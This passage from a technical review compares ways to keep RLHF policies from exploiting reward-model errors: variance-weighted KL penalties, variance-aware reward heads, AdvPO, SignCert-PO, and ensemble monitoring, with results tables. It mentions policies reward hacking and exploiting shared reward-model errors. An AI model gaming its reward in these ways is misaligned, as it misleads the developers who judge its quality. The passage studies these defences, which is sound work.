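where $\mu(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. The higher a response's variance, the less its reward affects its probability. (The formula in the paper leaves out $\mu(x)$, which would make the ideal policy depend on the arbitrary zero of the scores.)

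They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this objective and 80 with a constant penalty, then scored them with a larger reward model based on Llama 3.

| | Constant penalty | Penalty weighted by variance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reference score | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of the score across policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Policies that did worse than the starting policy | 29% | 5% |

The method did not improve the mean score by a statistically significant amount, but it made a bad outcome much less likely, which is useful to a developer who can do only one run.

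The main results don't show whether disagreement between members made the outcomes more alike. Multiplying the KL penalty by the variance also changes the penalty's average strength, and a stronger penalty alone could have the same effect. A third group of policies, with the KL penalty multiplied by a constant equal to the average variance, would have separated the two effects.

### Estimating uncertainty from one reward model

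A reward model can learn to predict a variance along with its score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give a single backbone two heads, one for the mean reward $r$ and one for the variance $s^2$. The probability that people prefer the first response is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

Comparisons alone cannot determine these values because, for example, doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Adding labels for whether a response passes a low and a high quality threshold solves this. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second. Under a normal distribution, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 2.

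In PPO, a reward model that predicted variances without these extra labels soon led to reward hacking, while the versions with them remained stable. In best-of-N, selection improved when the score was a low quantile of the predicted distribution, which penalises variance much as UWO does. However, the extra labels came from a strong reward model or from DeepSeek language models, and Fang and colleagues did not test an ordinary reward model with the same labels. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the labels' additional information about quality.

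The predicted variance also differs from the spread of an ensemble because it estimates how much people disagree about a response. That estimate can be high even when the model has little uncertainty about it. For a response unlike anything in its training data, the variance head has to extrapolate, as the reward head does.

Another approach measures how unfamiliar a response is. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) introduced AdvPO, which compares the reward model's final-layer features for a response with those of its training data. Ono and colleagues write out a closely related estimate. Let $u_i$ be the difference in features between the two responses in training pair $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that the model gives to the preferred one. The uncertainty about a feature difference $v$ is

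$$s(v) = \sqrt{v^\top H^{-1} v}, \qquad H = \rho I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,u_iu_i^\top$$

with ρ a small positive constant. Each training pair adds to $H$ in the direction in which its two responses differ. Suppose that many pairs differ in detail but few in formatting, so that $H$ is 1,000 in the first direction and 10 in the second. A difference of one unit then has an uncertainty of 0.03 for detail and 0.32 for formatting.

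Unlike disagreement between members, this estimate can flag an unusual format that every member of an ensemble would overrate. It would be less useful against a preference for length, because training pairs often differ in length, so the model would treat such differences as familiar.

### Checking the sign of each update

Ono and colleagues ask more narrowly how easily a small change in the reward model would reverse a training update. Their method, SignCert-PO, works with algorithms that sample several responses to a prompt, usually eight in their tests, and compare each response's score with the group's mean. The difference is the response's advantage $A_j$. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

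The score is a linear function of the final-layer features $h_j$, so the smallest change to the head's weights that flips the sign of the advantage has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the group's features. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$, with ε chosen from the values of $\Delta_j$ in the current batch.

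Suppose one response has an advantage of 0.6 and a distance of 2 from the group's average features, while another has an advantage of 1 and a distance of 10. Their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.3 and 0.1. With ε at 0.15, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.5. Training then discourages the response with the higher score, because its features are so unusual that a slight change in the reward model would make its advantage negative.

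The table shows how often each policy's responses beat those supplied with the dataset. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 judged the smaller policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the larger ones. All the methods except UWO train against a single reward model.

| Task and policy | Starting policy | No correction | UWO, three members | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
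| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO beat the ensemble in all six rows and added almost no time per training step. AdvPO beat it in four. With the smallest policy, AdvPO took about 45% longer per step than uncorrected training. Several entries come from a single run, and the ensemble may have been poorly tuned, so the table is stronger evidence that single-model methods can work than that they are better than a well-tuned ensemble.

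The 39-point gap in the first row also depends on when training stops. The uncorrected policy peaked at 55.8% before collapsing, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO, so a developer who knew when to stop could have had most of the benefit without correction. SignCert-PO also still needs a KL penalty, since quality collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very weak.

### Adding uncertainty back to a merged model

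None of these single-model methods appears to have been tried on a weight-averaged reward model, though their formulas allow it. SignCert-PO would be the easiest to add because it needs only the merged model's head and features. An AdvPO-style estimate would also require running the merged model once over the preference data to compute its features. A variance head would have to be part of every member before merging, and the quality thresholds would then also keep the members' scores on a common scale. Merging changes a model's features, so experiments would have to show whether the estimates still identify unreliable scores.

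A developer who averages the members' weights can also keep the original members. The merged model could score every response during training, while five members on another machine score a random 1%. This would add only 5% to the compute for scoring and would show whether the members' disagreement was growing, as it did when Coste's policies exploited the mean. The developer could treat growing disagreement as a warning, but it would not correct the reward. Even if disagreement stayed steady, the policy might not be improving, because it might have found an error that the merged model shares with all its members.
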